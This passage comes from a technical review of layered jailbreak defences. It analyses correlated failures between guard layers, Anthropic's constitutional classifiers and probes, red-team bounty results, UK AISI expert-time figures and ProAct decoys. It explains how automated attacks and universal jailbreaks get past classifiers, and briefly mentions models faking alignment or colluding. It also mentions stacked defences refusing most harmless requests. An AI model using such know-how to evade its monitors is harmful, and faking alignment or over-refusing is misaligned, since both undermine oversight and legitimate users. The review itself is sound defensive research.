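Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared which goals the attacker had achieved against each defence. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Separate runs of the attack on the undefended model had an average phi of 0.62 with one another, so the values for the defences are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. No pair of defences exceeded this average by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs.

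They next estimated how much of the correlation came from some goals being easier than others. They measured difficulty by how often the attack achieved each goal without a defence. Adjusting for this lowered the average phi of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. In a statistical model that gave every goal its own level of difficulty, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation.

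The largest remaining correlation, 0.27, was between the two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same examples. A shared mechanism would be most plausible for this pair. But the early probe distinguished two harmless collections of text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so both probes may be responding to topic.

These correlations compare the defences by goal, because each defence faced prompts tailored to it. Two defences could therefore fail on the same goal through different prompts, neither of which would get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed then collected 800 of the final prompts and ran every defence on all of them. The perplexity filter and the early probe had a phi of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the target model's own answers.

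Both filters were set to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions, so stricter settings might have caught more attacks. Even so, a tester who didn't also test the undefended model could have mistaken two inactive filters for two working filters that missed the same attacks.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several defences at once. The full stack, including the guard model, let through 2% of attacks, too few to learn much about the other layers. Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone.

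Multiplying the attacker's success rates against the six separate defences predicts a success rate of about 14% against all six combined. That is far too low, partly because each rate includes the same target model's refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. The attacker achieved 47% of the goals against every one of the six defences separately, which is a better prediction but still ten points too low.

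Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance probably explains much of it. The attack does not achieve exactly the same goals each time. Two runs on an undefended model that each succeed 74% of the time, with a phi of 0.62, would have only

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of the goals in common. For the two probes, which had almost no effect, the same method of prediction also gave 67%, while the attack actually succeeded 75% of the time. Most of that difference would have appeared with no defence at all.

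The results on harmless requests are better evidence that the layers interact. The full stack refused 83 of 100, while the undefended model refused 8 and no single layer refused more than 39. Tested separately, the layers refused 60 different requests between them, so the full stack refused another 23 that no layer had refused alone. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests.

When layers make the same mistakes, adding one stops fewer extra attacks but also refuses fewer extra harmless requests. The layers' separate refusals covered 60 of the 100 harmless requests, compared with about 81 if the layers had refused independently. In this stack, however, interactions between the layers added more refusals than this overlap avoided.

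The researchers repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, which resists attacks much better. Adjusting for difficulty removed only 34% of the average correlation. However, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of the goals without a defence, and the phi between separate runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, so comparisons between pairs of defences meant little. As on Vicuna, the six-layer stack let through more attacks than the separate results predicted (6.3% against 1.3%). Its strongest layer alone let through 5.3%.

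### A layer that almost never fails

The guard model's phi with each of the other defences on Vicuna was between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values might suggest that it misses different attacks, but phi cannot be high when one layer fails rarely and the other fails often. If layer A has the lower miss rate, the highest possible value is

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}.$$

The guard model let through 3% of goals and the perplexity filter 72%, so the correlation between their failures could be at most about 0.11. The measured value was 0.110, which means that practically every goal that got past the guard model must also have got past the filter, although the correlation looked negligible.

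Dividing phi by its maximum corrects for the unequal miss rates, but the result is still unreliable when there are few failures. With three failures in 100 attacks, one different result can change the correlation greatly. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the same guard model's failures on the same goals in three separate runs and obtained correlations of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. If a layer never fails in a test, phi is undefined.

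Butler and Finelli, at NASA, raised the same difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming that extremely reliable programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in a thousand cases. If they failed independently, a tester would need about a million cases to see one joint failure, and many more to estimate the rate. Independence is therefore hardest to check for the most reliable layers, which matter most to a defender.

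A more suitable attack can produce the missing failures. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to write the attacks, the guard model let through 19% of them, although the language model tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the original search. Most of the other defences did much better against these attacks than against the original search. A layer's strength and its correlation with other layers can both change with the attack.

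### Written rules and guard models

Alotaibi and Ahmed included a defence that used no model, the odd-token test, but it caught almost nothing. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) included a more useful defence without a model. The study examines gates that check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, for example to stop it from deleting a database.

Yang's written rules consist of 174 text patterns. Four language models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude, served as guard models and checked the same 1,119 labelled actions as the rules. The gates should have blocked 560 of these actions.

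The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and Claude Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action in 1.4% of cases, close to the 1.3% observed. Claude Haiku also missed 10.5%, so the two Claude models would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. The phi for the two models is 0.43, very close to the value in the invented example with two layers that each miss 10%.

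Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers. Let $P$ be the share of actions that every layer misses, and let $g$ be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Then

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

Two independent layers give exactly 2. For Haiku and Opus the result is $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second model adds about a third of an independent layer. Complete overlap gives the minimum, which is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ, so Yang reports it beside each result.

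The gates could also refer an action to a human. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 actions, which gives it a miss rate of 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The next table uses the stricter count, in which a referral is a miss:

| Combination | Effective layers |
|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 1.22–1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude model | 1.34–1.44 |
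| DeepSeek and one of the other four models | 1.26–1.34 |
| All four original models | 1.65 |
| Rules and one of the original models | 1.86–2.09 |

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 did slightly better, but this advantage is doubtful because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older batch with poor records. Yang later tested DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing with it helped no more than pairing with another Claude model would. Brilliant and colleagues' 1990 analysis of software similarly suggests that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

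Yang measured what a new layer contributes by adding one to each of the four possible sets of three models and counting the newly caught actions. The count covers all four sets, so the same action can be counted more than once.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Newly caught actions |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Written rules with extra cloud-security patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth model | 13.3% on average | 22 |
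| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra patterns reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack's coverage, because the models already caught those actions. The 50-pattern list missed most actions but caught a few that the models had missed. A developer who chose layers by their individual accuracy would have been misled in both cases. If referrals count as catches, the rules' advantage over a fourth model shrinks from 86 against 22 to 31 against 21.

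The choice of actions somewhat favoured the rules. Their developers had tuned them on one collection and patched them after a second exposed gaps, and the rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In the third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems, they missed 53%. An independent layer that misses half of the attacks can at best halve the number that get through.

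Yang did not establish that the rules and the models fail independently. The correlations were close to zero, but the margins of error were too wide for the planned test of independence. On a set of risky code from another research team, the rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules could avoid their patterns. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the models' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty, and the source of the rest is unknown.

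The reason layers fail together matters when a developer wants to replace one. If two guard models fail together because they share training data or methods, replacing one with a differently trained model may help. If they fail together because some attacks are hard for any model to recognise, another model will probably miss those attacks too. A check on something else, such as which actions an agent may take, then seems more promising.

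### Shared failures in alignment methods

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave safely, including systems much more capable than today's. Nobody can count joint failures in systems that do not yet exist, so Dung and Mai looked for failure modes that the methods share. A failure mode is a condition under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. Like the hard attacks in the example above, a condition that makes several methods likely to fail will tend to make them fail together.

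They compared seven methods against seven failure modes. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
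- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model that behaves well in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

A developer who used all three methods would therefore have less protection than the number of methods suggests.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal states directly and avoids most of the weaknesses that Dung and Mai attribute to debate. They assign only one failure mode to both methods, dangerous generalisation, but nobody has shown that the two work well together.

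The argument is a good reason not to multiply guessed failure rates, but it includes no measurement of correlation. Two methods can share a failure mode that rarely occurs, or one that harms one method much more than the other. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its classifications are unsettled. For example, they discuss iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. In the text they warn of deception and collusion between the systems, but in their table they list the method as free of both problems.

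## Deployed safeguards: Anthropic's classifiers and outside tests

Most of the defences described so far protected small or ageing models in research tests. Companies that sell leading models also surround them with layers of safeguards, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of the ones it uses. The safeguards it describes are meant only to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

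Building such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. A system can meet this standard even if it occasionally lets through a harmful answer, so the standard is much easier to meet than the one Willison applies to prompt injection, where a single successful attack may do all the damage.

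### Written rules and two classifiers

The first version, from January 2025, placed one guard model before Claude and another after it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone to purify restricted chemicals is not.
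2. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions in every category on the list, and then answers them.
3. Other programs add variety by translating, paraphrasing and disguising the examples. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks also writes new ones.
4. The researchers train the two guard models, which they call classifiers, on this collection and on a large amount of ordinary harmless text.

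If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples. Listing what is allowed matters as much as listing what is forbidden, because otherwise the classifiers tend to refuse anything that sounds like chemistry.

The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it, without access to the request. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops, even in mid-sentence.

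A guard that works this way cannot change its mind, since one high score ends the answer. The researchers built this into the training. By its later stages, the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens was the highest it had reached so far,

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $z_\tau$ is the raw score after $\tau$ tokens and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. A single false alarm early in a harmless answer therefore counted against the classifier for the rest of that answer.

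### Red-teaming the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system worked, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that range.

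A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts that an unguarded model had given. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

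But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and a filter that blocks that much would be expected to stop many jailbreaks. The test showed that strong protection was possible, but the refusal rate was too high for any company to impose on its customers.

The grading was less robust than the classifiers. Some of the best reports had reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, and others had elicited very long answers that happened to mention many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores imply. Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable for a test of the classifiers alone, but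 the leaked text would have been just as useful to an attacker.

To find out how much each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

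Safety training alone made little difference to how often these prompts succeeded. Success rates were low even without it, probably because so many of the prompts no longer asked for anything harmful. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what their results would mean for a real attacker. They took the best participant's score, six questions out of ten, as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent and partial answers are worthless, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is

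$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Both assumptions favour the defence, because partial answers may help an attacker, and an attacker who fails at one step can try again with another method. The researchers' full model has a few more details, and they present it only as an illustration.

They then built a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. On a set of jailbreak attempts that included new methods, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

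The abstract gives these figures next to the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but they come from a different system, which uses less compute and which Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated attacks. When the rules covered the full range of weapons, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the figure in the abstract.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Paid testers later found four jailbreaks in Anthropic's rebuilt version of the two-classifier system. Each made the model answer every target question with half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours' work.

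### The January 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) traced many of the failures to the separation between the two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material, or have Claude answer in terms that made sense only to somebody who had seen the request. The disguise also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one attack of this general kind and to 32% with another. The researchers found the gap between the two scores worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce Claude's capability less.

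They changed the design in three stages. They first replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the request and answer together as the answer appears. *SoK* found a similar benefit in harmless cases, where WildGuard made fewer mistakes when it checked the request and answer together. The exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the system needed 50% more computing.

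To save money, they then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one checks every exchange and passes those it flags, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one. It can flag far too many, because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing and the user never notices. This arrangement, known as a cascade, cut computing by a factor of 5.4. Of that, about a factor of three came from a newer version of the larger classifier.

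Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

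Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token for one open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A probe this simple makes mistakes if trained in the obvious way. One odd word can produce a very high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens. Labels are a harder problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often opens innocently, and a probe that learned to find harm in every token of it would learn to distrust innocent openings. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens at which the averaged score $\bar z_t$ is highest:

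$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A token with a score of 3 gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a token with a score of −2, so the innocent opening of a harmful exchange hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any confident false alarm, which matters because the classifier cannot take back a refusal.

On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe alone let through roughly 1.4%, almost as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did much better than either alone, and better than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the paired classifiers' scores were with each other, which fits the earlier evidence that a layer helps most when it checks something the others do not. The researchers chose the best mixture of probe and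 classifier on the same attempts they used to measure its performance, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The final decision combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

### Cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage with paid red-teamers. In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions.

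| System | Computing, relative to the two-classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in computing for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding of the four. Compared with the two-classifier system, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large enough to remove most of the economic argument against running such a guard on every conversation.

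The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares its final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the rebuilt two-classifier system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences between their rates mean little. Most of the fall from 0.38% seems to have come before the new design.

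Anthropic measured the 0.05% figure in December 2025 by running the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The figure is the share of all requests that the system flagged, so it includes real attacks as well as harmless requests. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 requests a day would see about five refusals. Any of the stacks in CASCADE would refuse far more if XSTest were representative of ordinary traffic.

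However, those refusals fall on a small group of users. If one request in a hundred concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell there, 0.05% of all traffic would be 5% of those requests. Sharma and colleagues had already found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for others. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% in August 2026. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic had come to regard most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary. The model still refused work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

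### What the eight questions show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even though an answer needed only half of an unguarded model's score to pass. This test, described in the body of the paper, is stricter on the defence than the abstract suggests, since the abstract describes the missing jailbreak as one with answers "comparable in detail" to an unguarded model's.

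The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability produced answers to six or seven of them at half detail. That probably makes it a universal jailbreak by Cunningham and colleagues' own definition, which is a jailbreak that consistently works on "a majority" of the target questions in a field.

The test also required a single method to answer all eight questions. Two partial methods that together covered all eight would not have counted, although a real attacker could use both. In the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues did add up each participant's best results across reports, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

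The eight questions also don't represent every question a weapon-builder might ask. In 2025, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and only four on the hardest, so substituting a few questions could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced four of the eight between testing the exchange classifier and testing the cascade, which makes the rows of the table harder to compare. The checklist came from an unguarded model's answers, so a high score means that an answer resembled those answers, not that its instructions would work.

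Chance matters as well. Testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions in 695,000 queries against the old two-classifier system. At that rate, a run of 198,000 queries would find 1.1 on average, and would find none with a probability of

$$e^{-4 \times 198/695} \approx 0.32.$$

So the old system, which testers had already broken four times, would have passed the same test about a third of the time. The high-risk vulnerabilities are slightly better evidence of progress. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in the final system, and one or none only about 12% of the time. These calculations treat every query as an equal and independent chance, which is unrealistic because people build on what they have learned. The later testers also had advantages over the earlier ones, including sample questions with their checklists and a top reward of $35,000. The final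 system is therefore probably harder to break than the old one, but this is not proven.

The choice of attackers may matter most. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the cascade, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The paper's results for the final system come from the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside groups for attacking "various versions" of the system, and one of those groups has published its own measurements.

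### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its red team attacks companies' safeguards with their cooperation and helps fix the weaknesses it finds. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not show how Anthropic's final system would have performed.

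The institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, because success rates cannot rank systems that all eventually fail. In two leading systems released six months apart, finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes in one and more than seven hours in the other, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the difference to additional layers of defence, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

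Davies (2025), the head of the red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team broke the earlier system with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying an existing method, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. A developer could have achieved part of that increase just by blocking attacks that anyone could look up. Doing so is worthwhile, but it wouldn't make new attacks 40 times harder to invent.

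The time needed to break safeguards also varies greatly within a single model. Davies reports that one system took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Testers quickly broke the safeguards on models with published weights, since anyone with the weights can switch off the outer layers and retrain the model not to refuse.

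General ability explains little of this. In a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks ($R^2$ = 0.097). Davies attributes the progress mainly to the money and engineering that companies put into protecting particular areas. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that safety training alone barely affected their testers' prompts.

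*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report from May, reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. In 2025 the typical time outside biology was closer to 10 minutes, so companies may now be protecting cybersecurity almost as carefully as biology. One model and one area are not enough to establish a trend, and the earlier figure may have come from another company's model.

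Expert time is a useful measure because it approximates the effort an attack requires and works for any kind of defence. A criminal who needs seven hours of a specialist's work has to find a specialist, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. However, Chouldechova and colleagues' objections to comparing success rates also apply to expert time, because it depends on the harmful goals, the standard for success and the attacker.

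Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". Several things make it rough:

- The institute gives one time per system, and luck plays a large part in a search. Anthropic's paid testers needed 30 hours to find one vulnerability and 100 to find another.
- Only the first attacker pays the full cost. If somebody publishes the method, the next person may need 10 minutes, as happened with the earlier of the institute's two systems.
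- An expert's hour depends on the tools at hand. The Star describes the team using software that sent thousands of automated prompts to a model until it gave in. Seven hours with such a tool could involve more attempts than a month of typing.
- Attackers improve. Davies says the team has developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress, so a time from 2026 may represent a harder target than the same time from 2024.
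- The clock measures how long it takes to get the model to comply. The institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The institute's seven hours cannot be compared with Anthropic's 1,736, because the institute's figure is the time experts took to succeed, while Anthropic's is the total for all participants, most of whom failed. If a hundred people each gave up after 17 hours, the total would be 1,700 hours, but nobody would have reached the 30 hours that the one known vulnerability took. In the 2025 programme, the average active participant spent about 26 hours, close to the average time that testers later needed to break the rebuilt version completely. A distribution of hours per person, with the successes marked, would be much more informative than either number.

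### Figures in system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. The cards and accompanying announcements contain many safety figures, but few measure the same thing.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model it has since updated, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. Because both models were tested on the same set, this is fairly good evidence of improvement, unless the new training used similar attacks. The result is less informative about the remaining risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time.

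The 91.5% figure also seems to measure only the model's trained refusals, since OpenAI attributes it to new training methods. OpenAI lists two other layers, classifiers that monitor the system and later detection of harmful accounts, so the complete product might stop many of the other requests too. OpenAI also says in its system card for Astra, on its deployment safety site, that the model can be more cautious with users whom the company has flagged as high-risk. An outside tester could therefore get different results from a new account and from one with a history of suspicious requests.

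The same card describes tests by people inside and outside the company, new rounds of automated attacks, and regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to check that the fixes still work. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming, and was better at avoiding needless refusals.

The safety of Anthropic's recent models depends on which layers of safeguards are switched on. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A jailbreak rate for "the model" would therefore mean little without the name of the version tested. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1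 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that the safety instructions on its chat service improved the results.

For Fable 5.1, the card reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK explains that assessors add four scores to get a rating from informational to critical, and may raise the rating if it seems to understate the danger. A publicly shared prompt that switched off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks would be rated critical. If the card uses this scale, its finding is compatible with any number of less severe jailbreaks.

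The redeployment followed US export controls that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. This result is much narrower than OpenAI's 91.5% because it covers a single attack that the developers already knew about, and a regression test should show a rate like this after a repair.

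Companies and attackers may not agree on whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later listed which cyber harms its classifiers are meant to stop and which they are not. Both sides can check a claim against this list, although Anthropic also decides what counts as a failure.

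Prompt injection results raise the same difficulties. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 did, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. Newer tests are useful because strong models now resist nearly all of the standard AgentDojo attacks. But results from a new benchmark can't be compared with figures in older cards, or with other companies' models until those companies run the same test. Anthropic also reports a familiar trade-off in coding tests related to cybersecurity, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

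These numbers can't be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI because they measure different things. One is the share of requests refused, another is the share of attacks blocked for a single technique, and a third is a judgement about the worst attack found. An outside tester could produce a ranking by giving the same experts the same goals, time and kind of account for every product. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to having such data, but it doesn't name the systems compared in its report and says the report does not aim to compare particular models or developers. Withholding the names may help keep companies willing to cooperate, but it prevents customers from using the best available evidence to choose between products.

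## ProAct: answering attackers with false successes

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, the attacker can see that the attempt has failed. ProAct, a defence from Columbia University, instead replaces the refusal with a harmless decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker stops trying. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues) introduced ProAct in October 2025 and was revised in February 2026.

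The decoy is meant to fool automated attack programs such as PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts and another judges the target model's replies. If the target refuses, the program uses that feedback to revise its prompt and tries again. With enough attempts, it may find a prompt that works. When the judge reports a harmful answer, the program records a success and stops.

### The objective and the three components

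Two verdicts on a reply matter here. $S_j$ is the verdict of the attacker's judge and $S_g$ is the true one, and each is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. ProAct makes use of the replies on which they differ. If $\mathcal{T}(p)$ is the defended system's reply to prompt $p$, and $P_A$ is the set of prompts the attacker sends, the aim is to choose a system that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \in P_A}\big[S_j(\mathcal{T}(p))\,\big(1 - S_g(\mathcal{T}(p))\big)\big].$$

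The product inside the brackets is 1 only for a harmless reply that the attacker's judge takes for a harmful one:

| Reply | Attacker's judge | True verdict | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy that fools the judge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taken literally, the formula ranks a refusal no higher than real help with a crime. It also leaves out harmless requests, because the average covers only the attacker's prompts. ProAct has to deal with both problems through its design, which has three components, each a language model with its own instructions:

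1. A monitor decides when to use a decoy. In the October version, this was an intent analyser, which read the request and the conversation so far and judged whether the user meant harm. It voted several times, and one verdict had to lead by at least two votes. The February version has a refusal monitor, which reads the request together with the target model's reply and decides whether the model declined. Both reduce a malicious request to a topic of at most five words.
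2. A defender writes a decoy on that topic. It never sees the request itself, which makes it less likely to give real help by accident. Many decoys are strings of symbols or code that look like encoded instructions but contain nothing harmful.
3. A surrogate evaluator stands in for the attacker's judge, which the defender has no access to. If the decoy does not look harmful enough, the evaluator's reasons go back to the defender, which tries again. If the attempts run out, ProAct sends the last decoy anyway.

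ProAct is a unified framework in the sense that its refusal monitor can act on a refusal from any other layer, whether that is the model's own training, an input guard or an output filter. ProAct can respond to all of these refusals in the same way, but it depends on the other layers to recognise attacks. If none of them refuses a request, ProAct has no refusal to replace, and the user gets the model's real answer.

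### Four attacks on six models

For the October version, Zhao and colleagues used 100 harmful goals from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench. They took another 100 from AIR-Bench, which is based on regulations and company policies, after removing goals that current models do not treat as unsafe.

PAIR, TAP and DAGR put the whole request into one message, while X-Teaming spreads it over a conversation. Three of ProAct's creators had also helped to create DAGR. The target models were Vicuna-13B, Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1-mini, all well behind current models. With four attacks, four benchmarks and six models, there were 96 results. Here are the averages over the six models for two of the benchmarks:

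| Attack | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, ProAct | AIR-Bench, no defence | AIR-Bench, ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 37.7% | 0.5% | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| TAP | 49.7% | 1.7% | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| DAGR | 86.3% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| X-Teaming | 93.7% | 47.3% | 94.5% | 62.7% |

ProAct almost completely stopped PAIR and TAP, the two weaker attacks. DAGR and X-Teaming still succeeded about 40% to 60% of the time, so an operator who relied on ProAct alone would have to plan for attacks succeeding at that rate.

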